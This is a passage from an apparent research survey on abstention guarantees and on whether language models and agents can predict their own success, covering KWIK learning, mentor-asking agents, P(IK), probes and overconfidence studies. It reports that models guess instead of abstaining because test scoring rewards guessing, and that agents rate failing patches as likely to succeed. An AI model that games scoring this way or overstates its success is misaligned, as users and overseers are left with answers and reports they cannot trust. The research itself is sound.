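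The theorem concerns the width of ranges, but the same arithmetic applies to the tasks a system keeps. Suppose a developer wants an error rate of at most 10% on every kind of task that makes up 1% or more of those kept. The crude method requires an overall error rate of at most 0.1%. Establishing this with 95% confidence at a single fixed threshold takes about 3,000 graded tasks with no errors. Covering kinds of task that are a hundred times rarer takes about 300,000. To get its error rate that low, the system would also have to hand off many tasks it could have done.

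Much more can be guaranteed for groups that someone names in advance, such as men under 25. The developer can check each group separately and, for a patient who belongs to several groups, use the widest range that any of them requires. This works if there are enough cases for the variety of groups. The usual measure of variety is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can divide up in every possible way. If d measurements describe each patient, and each group contains all patients within some distance of a given patient, the VC dimension is d + 1. When this is small compared with the number of cases in the smallest group of interest, the ranges are nearly as narrow as this type of method allows. When d is more than twice the number of cases, as with 4,000 measurements per patient and fewer than 2,000 cases, the earlier impossibility result applies again, for a slightly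 stronger version of the requirement.

If a system has narrow weak spots, someone has to think of the relevant group of tasks in advance, just as with separate thresholds for programming and law.

### Answering only when every candidate agrees

Stronger guarantees need assumptions about the tasks. Suppose the right answers follow a rule without noise, and the system has a list of candidate rules that includes the true one. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that the system can then avoid errors altogether by discarding every candidate that conflicts with its training examples and answering only where all the remaining candidates agree. The true rule is always among those remaining, so a unanimous answer must be right.

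Suppose a factory rejects metal parts above some width, and a system has to learn the limit. It has seen a 40 mm part pass and a 60 mm part fail. Any limit between the two fits both examples, so the system can answer for parts below 40 mm or above 60 mm but not for those in between. More examples narrow the gap. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no method that never errs can answer more often than this one, which answers only when all the candidate rules that fit the examples agree. They also prove that for a finite list of candidates, the share of tasks it declines shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of examples. They note that this method differs from the usual practice of putting a threshold on a confidence score.

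If the list of candidates is infinite, the system may have to decline every task. Suppose the candidates are all the straight lines that could separate two labels on a sheet of paper, every input lies on a circle, and all the examples so far have the same label. Some line can always separate a new point on the circle from the old ones, so the candidates disagree about every new point. Real data are often easier to handle. When the inputs come from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, the system can answer a guaranteed share of tasks without error.

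*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes a framework, KWIK, in which an opponent may choose the tasks, so they need not come from a fixed source. For each task, the learner must either give an accurate answer or output "I don't know", after which it sees the right answer. One inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must stay below a chosen limit. The learner must also keep its number of "don't knows" under a cap, since otherwise it could succeed by never answering.

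When the list of N candidates is finite and there is no noise, the cap on "I don't know" outputs is N − 1. As before, the learner answers only if the remaining candidates agree. If they disagree, it outputs "I don't know" and sees the right answer, which rules out at least one candidate. After N − 1 such outputs, only the true candidate can be left, so the learner answers every later question.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where one patron starts fights and another, if present, prevents them. With three patrons, Ann, Ben and Cal, there are six candidates for who has which role, so the learner never needs more than five "don't knows". If Ann and Ben come in first, a fight will break out only if Cal is the peacemaker. The candidates therefore give different predictions, and the learner says "don't know". If there is a fight, two candidates remain, with Cal as the peacemaker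 and either Ann or Ben as the troublemaker. If all three patrons come the next evening, both candidates predict peace, so the learner can answer without knowing who starts the fights. If Ann comes alone, the two predictions differ, and the outcome shows which of them is correct. With 20 patrons there are about a million possible groups of guests but only 380 candidates, so the learner needs at most 379 "don't knows".

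The ban on guessing can slow learning greatly. Suppose the right answer is "yes" only when every condition in an unknown set holds, and 40 conditions might belong to the set. A learner that guesses "no" when in doubt makes at most 41 mistakes. A KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^20 "don't knows", or about a million. Noise also slows learning. Li and colleagues' formula requires 185 trials to learn a single success rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, and a system with uneven abilities has a different success rate for each kind of task.

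A more serious weakness is that the true rule must be on the list. Suppose a fight breaks out whenever Ann, Ben and Cal are all in the bar, but all six candidate rules predict peace in that case. The learner, following the method exactly, predicts peace and is wrong. It never discovers the error, because in this framework it sees the right answer only after it says "don't know".

A machine with a short list of possible faults might meet these conditions. A language model is far from meeting them, because nobody can list the rules it might have learned and many of its tasks have no single right answer.

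### A batch of unfamiliar tasks

Some very simple rules cannot be learned when an opponent chooses the tasks one at a time. Goldwasser and colleagues mention the interval, where the right answer is "yes" between two unknown points on a line and "no" elsewhere. They avoid this problem by giving the system a batch of test tasks, without the answers, before it decides which to answer. These tasks can be of any kind, even ones picked by an opponent who knows the classifier.

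Their algorithm first trains a classifier on labelled examples. It then searches the same family of rules for a rival that agrees with the classifier on the training examples but disagrees with it on many tasks in the batch. It rejects the tasks on which the two differ, and repeats the search until it finds no more rivals. The algorithm has to examine tasks as a batch. For example, a spammer who finds one image that fools a filter can send thousands of copies, each of which looks harmless by itself. A rival rule that differs from the filter only on that image would disagree with it on thousands of tasks, enough for the algorithm to reject them all.

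With high probability, the sum of two error measures is then at most a small number ε. One is the share of ordinary tasks, like those in training, that the system rejects. The other is the share of tasks from the new source that it keeps and gets wrong. The guarantee sets no fixed limit on how many new tasks the system rejects, and if they are completely unlike the training data, it may reject them all. The second measure is a share of all the new tasks, including the rejected ones, so the error rate among the tasks it keeps can be much higher than ε. If ε is 1% and the system keeps only 5% of the new tasks, a fifth of its answers to those tasks could be wrong.

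The guarantee holds only if the right answers follow a rule from a family with a limited VC dimension, and that rule stays the same between training and use. With a VC dimension of d and n training examples, the bound ε on errors and rejections shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n). Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this rate is close to the best possible. If we ignore constants and logarithms, a family with d = 10 requires 100,000 examples to bring ε down to 1%. If even the best rule in the family is wrong on a share η of the tasks, no method can guarantee errors and rejections below the order of √η, so a 1% error rate for the best rule can mean errors and rejections of roughly 10%.

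Some real systems could supply the batch. A website can check the day's images every night, and a hospital can re-examine a month of scans and might find a cluster of odd ones. An assistant that has to reply at once can only run this check afterwards. The limit on the family of rules is harder to meet. A network with billions of adjustable numbers can represent so many rules that the bound would be meaningless for any realistic amount of data. The idea may still be useful where the proof doesn't apply. In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters and tested it on a mixture of lower-case and capitals. A simple version of the method kept accuracy high, and most of the letters it rejected were capitals.

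### Asking a mentor

When some errors are irreparable, a low average error rate isn't enough. An agent with a 0.1% chance of disaster at each step has only about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of getting through 1,000 steps safely. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore judge an agent by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent never observes how dangerous its own actions were. The goal is for it to become almost as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often.

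Trial and error can't provide such a guarantee, because the agent can't tell whether an untried action is harmless or disastrous. Plaut and colleagues instead assume that lessons carry over between similar situations. If a mentor ignores a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, it is probably safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot that is otherwise the same. Formally, if the agent in situation x copies what the mentor would do in situation x′, the loss of safety is at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L. The agent can then learn as usual in familiar situations and ask for help in unfamiliar ones.

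This assumption alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent must either keep asking at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Roughly, this is because the safe action can change at more points than the agent has asked about. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a rule simple enough to learn in a setting without catastrophes, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor's falls to zero as the number of steps grows, and so does the rate at which it asks.

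*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also do their job well, in settings where a bad step can permanently close off good options. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, again with ever fewer questions. But the guaranteed progress can be extremely slow. The bound on the average shortfall shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n + 2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about four million times as many with ten.

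Some evidence suggests that asking for help also works in practice. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* tests it in CoinRun, a video game in which agents often learn a goal that matches the intended one only during training. The study compared several methods for deciding when an agent should ask a supervisor for help, and asking consistently improved the results.

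Many real applications could provide a mentor, such as the human driver in a robotic vehicle or a doctor who oversees an AI doctor. Plaut and colleagues suggest perhaps avoiding applications for which no reliably safe mentor exists. The assumption about similar situations is harder to satisfy, especially in language, where adding the word "not" to an instruction can reverse the right action. A developer would need a measure of distance that puts the two instructions far apart, and building one would require already knowing which small differences matter.

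## Do language models know which questions they can answer?

The guarantees in the previous section hold for any confidence score, but a system can meet them and still handle many tasks itself only if its score separates well the tasks it can do from those it can't. Language models provide several candidate scores. Researchers have tested these mostly on single questions with short answers that a program can mark, which are simpler than tasks with many steps.

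### P(True) and P(IK)

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. When the answer is a single letter, these probabilities can be used directly as a measure of confidence. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested models with up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model's probabilities for the letters were well calibrated. Open questions are harder because the probability of one answer can be split between different wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

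Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer an open question, then read the question again with its own answer and choose between "(A) True" and "(B) False". The probability it gave to "(A)", called P(True), measures its confidence in the answer. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 50% and was poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved the calibration. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them also helped, especially when the answers were short. Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were right far more often than its answers in general, and this gap grew with model size. But small models' answers were the easiest for models of every size to judge, so wrong answers may become harder to spot as models improve.

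P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is an estimate made before the model answers. Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer each of many trivia questions 30 times and counted the right answers. They then gave the model an extra output and trained it to predict the share of right answers from the question alone. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the target was two-thirds. On new trivia questions, the predictions were very well calibrated and separated the questions the model could answer from those it couldn't well. The table shows how well they separated other kinds of question (AUROC, largest model).

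| Test questions | After training on trivia only | After training on the first four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing short programs | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Calibration carried over to new tasks less well than sorting did. After training on trivia alone, the model sorted arithmetic questions almost perfectly, but its Brier score was 0.19, compared with 0.04 once arithmetic was part of the training. It resembled System B in the first section. On the last-word task it gave low estimates to nearly every question, and its Brier score was 0.43, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always estimating 50%.

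Most of these errors were underconfidence, which leads to unnecessary hand-offs but not to wrong answers. The model may not err in this direction on an unfamiliar kind of question, however, because the direction depended on which other kinds it had been trained on. On GSM8K problems, which were in neither training set, training on more kinds of question made the model better at separating the problems it could solve from those it couldn't, but also turned it from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

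P(IK) also responded sensibly to new information. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model estimated an 18% chance that it could answer correctly. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised the estimate to 78%, although the training had included no such articles. Hints for maths problems also raised the estimate. Good hints raised it more, but even bad ones raised it somewhat. A system could therefore use such an estimate to decide whether to look something up, then recalculate it after the search.

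### Other signals of confidence

Token probabilities take almost no effort to collect, but later training can distort them. Kadavath and colleagues found very poor calibration in models that had gone through reinforcement learning based on human ratings. Flattening all the probabilities by one fixed amount largely corrected the calibration on three sets of questions. When a company doesn't reveal token probabilities, users can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

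Another signal is agreement among several answers to the same question. Simple counting again treats different wordings of the same answer as different answers, so semantic entropy groups answers by meaning. If p is each group's share of the answers, the entropy is −Σ p log p, which is zero when all the answers agree and grows as they spread out. Suppose a model answers a question ten times. Eight answers say Paris, in three wordings that occur four, two and two times, and two say Lyon in identical words. Treating every wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 1.33 (with natural logarithms), while grouping by meaning gives 0.50. The model must answer each question many times, and the method misses consistent errors, since a model that wrongly says Lyon all ten times has an entropy of zero.

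Researchers can also look inside the model. As a network processes a question, its layers compute long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that makes predictions from these numbers. *Towards Fully Exploiting LLM Internal States to Enhance Knowledge Boundary Perception* (2025) points out that most studies of confidence have read the activations after the model has answered. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) read them at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything.

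Their probe is very simple. They averaged the activations for the questions that a model went on to answer correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction, w. For a new question with activations h, the score is

(h − μ) · w / ‖w‖,

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. A high score means that the question lies towards the side of the correct answers. They trained the probe on trivia for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested it on other questions. One comparison was with the model's stated confidence. The other was with an "assessor", a separate program that predicts success from a general-purpose numerical summary of the question's text and has no access to the model's activations. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the six models:

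| Test questions | Probe | Stated confidence | Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (used for training) | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Stated confidence was close to useless for several of the smaller models. The largest, Llama 3.3 70B, did better, and on simple arithmetic its stated confidence (0.91) beat the probe (0.84). So stated confidence may work poorly partly because the other models are small. The probe needed little data. About 160 trivia questions gave robust results, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of nearly 50,000.

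All three methods failed on GSM8K, and training the probe on more trivia questions didn't help. But a probe trained on GSM8K worked reasonably well on new GSM8K problems. The activations therefore contain some information about whether the model will succeed on these problems, but in a different direction from the one that predicts success on factual questions. Finding that direction requires graded examples of the same kind of task.

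Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, ask the model whether it can answer a question accurately and measure the probability of "Yes" before it writes anything. Their fuller method, Internal Confidence, makes the same calculation at many layers and tokens and takes a weighted average, with the most weight on the last layer and the last token. For the small model Phi-3-mini, the plain "Yes" probability had an average AUROC of 0.60 across two sets of factual questions and GSM8K, compared with 0.58 for the best method based on ordinary token probabilities. On GSM8K alone, the AUROC of the "Yes" probability was only 0.53. Needing no graded examples for training is an advantage, but with scores this low, a system would keep many questions that it should hand off.

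### Self-knowledge or question difficulty?

Any of these scores could be good because it reflects how hard a question is in general. Knowing a question's general difficulty would be enough if a system failed only on questions that are hard for everyone. But a system with uneven abilities also fails on questions that look easy, and it needs information about itself to predict those failures.

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether a model's estimates of its own success contain information specific to that model. They took two models of equal size that had learned from different collections of text and trained each to predict its own success. They then picked out the trivia questions that only one of the two got right, 650 for model A and 826 for model B. Model A's average predicted chance of success, called P(IK), was 46% on the questions that only it got right and 41% on those that only B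 got right. Model B's average was 48% on the questions that only it got right and 41% on those that only A got right. So the estimates contain some information specific to each model, but not much.

The probe results are somewhat stronger evidence. The assessor was slightly better than the probe on trivia, but it got much worse on most other subjects, while the probe did not. If the probe had detected only the general difficulty of a question, the assessor, which reads the question, should have done about as well. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods use different numerical summaries of the question, and one may carry over better to new subjects.

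*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a report on the forum LessWrong, describes a test that doesn't rely on what models say about themselves. In the Delegate Game, a model sees how well a teammate did on earlier questions. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming for the highest team score. The experimenters had already recorded which questions the model got right alone. Eight of 11 models raised the score by more than chance on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, but only two did so on short factual questions.

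Much of that difference came from models that delegated far too often or too rarely, and from answers that changed between the first test and the game. The report therefore gives the correlation between a model's decision to answer and its earlier success, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Most models were above chance on every set of questions, but the highest correlation was 0.32. For a model that gets half the questions right and delegates half of them, a correlation of 0.32 means making the right choice about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of this modest success may come from surface cues, such as the length of the question.

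A second experiment in the same report tests whether models can predict their own answers. The experimenters tell a model that its earlier answer to a multiple-choice question was wrong, whether or not it was, and ask for a different one without showing the earlier answer. To comply reliably, the model must work out what it would have said. Several models changed their answers more often than when told only that the earlier answer had been lost. But their success was limited, and added randomness could explain it for some models. The evidence that models can predict whether they will be right is therefore better than the evidence that they can predict what they will say.

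### Asking about effort instead of confidence

If a model's stated confidence is unreliable, asking it a different question might be more useful. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on questions from 38 tasks, ranging from chess and coding to proverbs and moral judgement. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with six other things: its understanding, ability and self-esteem, how much effort the task took, how pleasant it was, and how relevant it was to the model's goals.

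Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. Using the best rating for each model instead of confidence raised the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10 on average, depending on model type and task difficulty. These figures probably overstate the benefit a little, because picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results favours ratings that did well by chance. But effort came out ahead across many models and also gave the least overoptimistic estimates, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The ratings of pleasantness, self-esteem and goals added almost nothing by themselves.

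Effort ratings were most useful for tasks that required reasoning, while confidence and ability ratings did better on factual recall. This makes sense, since recalling a fact takes little work whether the answer is right or wrong. Failure was also easier to predict for recall than for multi-step reasoning, which fits the probes' weaker results on GSM8K. Larger models gave lower effort ratings on the same tasks, so the ratings seem to reflect more than the wording of the task. Bhattacharyya and colleagues do not claim that the models are introspecting, and a model doesn't need to introspect to hand off questions.

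People are overconfident too, but they seem better at learning from an attempt. Trent Cash, Danny Oppenheimer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared people with four language models on trivia, predictions of American football results and Academy Awards, and a drawing game like Pictionary. Bittel reports in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* that both groups overestimated their scores beforehand. Afterwards, people moved their estimates closer to the truth, while the models tended, if anything, to become more overconfident. In the drawing game, Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify 10.03 of 20 sketches, identified 0.93 on average, and then estimated that it had got 14.40 right.

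This resembles what Kaddour and colleagues saw when a finished but faulty patch raised an agent's confidence. However, the experiments ran over two years and included model versions that are now old. Estimates of a total score also can show only overconfidence, not whether a model could have picked out the few sketches it did identify.

### Low confidence without "I don't know"

Even a good internal signal is useless for handing off questions if the model answers anyway. Some of the six models in the probe study replied "I don't know" without being told they could, and the questions that got this reply had the lowest probe scores. But other evidence suggests that models often fail to act on such signals.

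Bhattacharyya and colleagues let models decline hard questions, with or without first reflecting on their confidence, effort and ability. The table shows each model's accuracy on the questions it answered.

| | No declining allowed | Declining allowed | After reflecting on confidence | After reflecting on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.2% | 32.2% | 35.2% | 41.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 44.4% | 45.7% | 53.4% |
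| GPT 5.2 mini | 38.5% | 44.8% | 45.6% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52.4% | 52.5% | 52.8% | 53.2% |

Reflection helped Claude and DeepSeek considerably, though Claude still got more than half of the questions it attempted wrong. Gemini's accuracy hardly changed. Its ratings before each task helped predict whether it would succeed, but it rarely used them to decline questions it would get wrong. For such a model, a separate program that applies a threshold to the ratings might work better than letting the model decide.

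Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, studied questions that nobody should answer outright because they rest on a false premise, lack essential information or have no known answer. They tested 20 models on 20 data sets and found that larger models were little better at abstaining. Extra training in reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where such training improves answers to ordinary questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) offers a partial explanation, finding that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but still fail to abstain.

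Some questions can't be answered by anyone, while others are only beyond a particular model. A model should usually return an unanswerable question to the person who asked it, and pass a question that is only beyond its own ability to someone more capable. It could be good at recognising one kind and bad at the other.

In *Line of Duty*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) asked five models to invent tasks that they could do and tasks that they couldn't, for reasons such as lack of expertise, missing context or ethical limits. Each model later attempted 800 of its own tasks, half of each sort, and could declare any of them infeasible. The best result was 80% agreement between the two stages, while a model that attempted everything would have scored 50%. (According to the abstract, models are unsure of their abilities more than 80% of the time, but the results support a figure of at least 20%.) When the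 limit was expertise or computing power, all five models more often invented a task as feasible and later declared it infeasible than the reverse.

The test measures consistency, which is weaker than self-knowledge. A model that always calls a task feasible and always fails it would be perfectly consistent. Disagreement is more informative because it shows that at least one of the two judgements was wrong.

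### Does scoring teach models to guess?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues blame much of this reluctance to abstain on the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a chance p of being right earns p points on average and declining earns 0, so a model with any chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for declining.

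Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first declines the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on all 40, gets 4 right and scores 64. It ranks higher despite giving 36 false answers, so a developer who selects models by test score will prefer it.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. This is Chow's rule with c = 1 − t, so answering raises the expected score exactly when p is above t. At a target of 75%, the penalty is 3 points, so the first model would still score 60 and the second would score 64 − 108 = −44.

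Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of these errors to the initial training on text, not to scoring. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it has barely seen. They prove that, under certain assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a calibrated model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but right-or-wrong scoring discourages this.

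If reasoning training rewarded only right answers, its effect on abstention is what this argument would predict. But the training changes many things at once, and the argument shows only which behaviour earns the most points, not that models guess because of the scoring. A direct test would train two copies of a model identically, except that only one is penalised for wrong answers, then compare them on kinds of question left out of the training. If both guessed equally often, scoring would seem to be a minor cause. If the penalised copy declined more often but was no better at choosing which questions to decline, the penalty would have made it more cautious without improving its self-knowledge.

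An older result suggests that scoring isn't the only reason models guess instead of admitting ignorance. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", their largest model chose it too rarely, even after seeing worked examples. This model had learned only to predict text, with no later training to score well on tests, so its reluctance to reject the available answers evidently had another cause. However, choosing "none of the above" isn't quite the same as admitting ignorance.

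Better scoring also can't supply a confidence signal that is missing, so a model would still answer the questions in its blind spots.

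## Can agents predict whether they will finish a task?

An agent's success is probably harder to predict than a model's success on a short question, because it depends on things the task description leaves out, such as what the existing code contains and how each command turns out. An early estimate is also more useful for an agent, since a failed attempt can spend money on paid tools and leave changed files behind.

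### Before any work

Barkan and colleagues began with tasks that need only one reply. They used 1,140 short Python problems from BigCodeBench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). They showed a model each problem, told it not to solve it, and asked how likely it was to succeed, as a percentage. They also warned it that a later failure would be a "very costly mistake". In a separate conversation, the model wrote the program, and automatic tests checked it.

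Every model overestimated its success rate, despite the warning. Most were better than chance at distinguishing problems they would solve from those they wouldn't. In the Llama and GPT families, models with higher general ability were no better at predicting their own success. The Claude family was the only one in which models with higher general ability were less overconfident and better at distinguishing the problems. Most Claude models were still worse at distinguishing them than several Llama and GPT models.

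Two caveats apply to these results. The percentage a model writes may not guide its behaviour, although in a companion experiment the models' choices to accept or decline paid tasks closely followed their stated estimates. The models also had to answer without hidden reasoning, so the results may understate what a reasoning model could do if it used that reasoning to think about its abilities.

The terminal tasks in *Blind Spots* take many steps, so a model can't solve them while estimating its chance of success. Each model saw only the task description and gave five estimates. The researchers averaged these and compared the average with the results of up to 32 attempts at the task. They used the 100 tasks in TBLite and the 89 harder tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1.

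| | TBLite: success rate | TBLite: overconfidence | Terminal-Bench 2.1: success rate | Terminal-Bench 2.1: overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and the other two models have 9 billion each, but the TBLite results may not show that larger models know themselves better. Adding the columns for TBLite gives average predicted success rates of about 86% for GLM-5.2, 77% for Tmax-9B and 80% for Qwen3.5-9B, which are much closer together than the models' actual rates. Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training for terminal work, succeeded 13 points more often than Qwen and predicted a success rate only about 3 points lower, so most of the fall in overconfidence came from doing better at the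 tasks.

The Brier scores on TBLite were 0.21 for GLM-5.2, 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. If each model had instead given its own average success rate for every task, like System A in the first section, the scores would have been 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24. The comparison is slightly unfair because the models had no record of their past results. But a developer would have that record, and using it alone would have scored better than the models' judgement of individual tasks. The study did not measure discrimination, so it can't show how well the estimates, once corrected, would separate the tasks a model finishes from those it doesn't.

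Two tasks show how much the accuracy of the estimates varied. On one, Qwen predicted an 18% chance of success and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times. On the other, both models predicted 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen never did.

Even perfect estimates made in advance can't fully separate successes from failures, because the same agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Qwen solved 42% of the TBLite tasks on an average attempt but 85% at least once in 32 attempts. If an agent has a 70% chance on half of its tasks and a 30% chance on the rest, and states exactly those numbers, its AUROC is only 0.70, even though no estimate made before the attempts could do better. An in-advance AUROC of 0.6 is therefore less bad than it looks. Estimates made during an attempt should be able to beat this limit, because some of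 the chance events that affect the outcome have already happened.

### While the work is under way

Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes a reported fault in an existing program. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. It estimated its chance of eventual success after each call and again after submitting its work. The researchers told it that accurate estimates mattered more than success on the task.

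For most models, the estimates didn't improve as the agents learned more about each task, though the researchers had expected them to. All ten models were overconfident (GPT-5.1 counts twice, with hidden reasoning on and off). Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less overconfident. The final estimates were significantly better than the first ones at separating tasks the agent would finish from those it wouldn't for only four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without hidden reasoning.

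The Sonnet models at first got better at telling tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, but then became worse at it than when they started. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and slowly on tasks they would fail. Suppose an agent's confidence starts at 70% on tasks it will solve and 60% on tasks it will fail. After ten calls, it has reached 90% and 65%, so the two kinds are easy to tell apart. After forty calls, its confidence on the tasks it will fail has reached 88%, and the difference has almost gone. Several Sonnet models improved significantly again when they reflected on their submitted work.

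Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes worse, on both overconfidence and sorting. This surprised Barkan and colleagues, who had thought that reasoning training would encourage models to correct course and calibrate their confidence. The result also shows that the ban on hidden reasoning in the first experiment is not the only reason for poor estimates.

Kaddour and colleagues had one agent attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical fix changes about 100 lines across four files. A second agent, built on the same model, read the record so far and estimated the chance of success when the work was a quarter, half and three-quarters done.

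| | Actual success | Average estimate at 25%, 50%, 75% | AUROC at 25%, 50%, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

Average confidence mostly fell towards the true rates, but it fell on good runs as well as bad ones, and the averages for the two stayed within 5 percentage points of each other. For GPT and Gemini, the size of the fall had no significant relation to the outcome. For Claude, the relation was weak (p = 0.04, where p is the probability of seeing a relation at least this strong by chance), and confidence fell more on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on tasks that failed (38 points). This may be because confidence started higher on the successes, which left more room for it to fall. Still, anyone who used a sharp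 drop in confidence as a signal to stop Claude would probably have stopped good runs more readily than bad ones.

Average confidence rose during the work in one study and fell in the other, even though both included Claude models. The studies used different versions of Claude and asked different questions. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked an observer and told it to look for signs of confusion. Whether average confidence rises or falls seems to depend heavily on such choices, so a falling estimate alone doesn't show that an agent has noticed trouble.

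### Judging the finished work

Kaddour and colleagues also compared estimates made before and after the work. The agent estimating beforehand could read the task and the existing code, and the agent reviewing afterwards could also see the finished patch. Neither could run any code. Some reviewers were told to find bugs before giving an estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
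|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Calibration error after the work | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Calibration error after a search for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

The overconfidence is far too large to be due to sampling chance. Across all three models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed patches put the probability of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful patches put it below 30%.

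The difference between predictions made before and after the work is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude's AUROC runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it, and GPT's intervals overlap even more. None of the differences is statistically significant. All three go in the same direction, but that would happen by chance a quarter of the time. With only 22 successes for Gemini and 35 for GPT, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from seeing the patch. So there is good evidence that reviewers sorted patches poorly, but only weak evidence that they did worse than agents that had seen no patch.

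Searching for bugs improved calibration for every model. GPT improved only because its confidence fell uniformly, as described in the first section. A uniform drop brings average confidence closer to the actual success rate when most patches fail, but doesn't help separate good patches from bad ones. Gemini's confidence fell by 18 points on bad patches and 5 on good ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Larger drops on bad patches would be expected if the models had found real faults, but neither difference is significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09). The search also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

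In one case, looking for bugs clearly improved the prediction. A patch for a library catalogue, which ultimately failed, added a new identifier to the list of fields that a search should fetch. The ordinary reviewer saw a small, sensible addition and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further, found that a later function would drop the field from the results, and gave it 25%.

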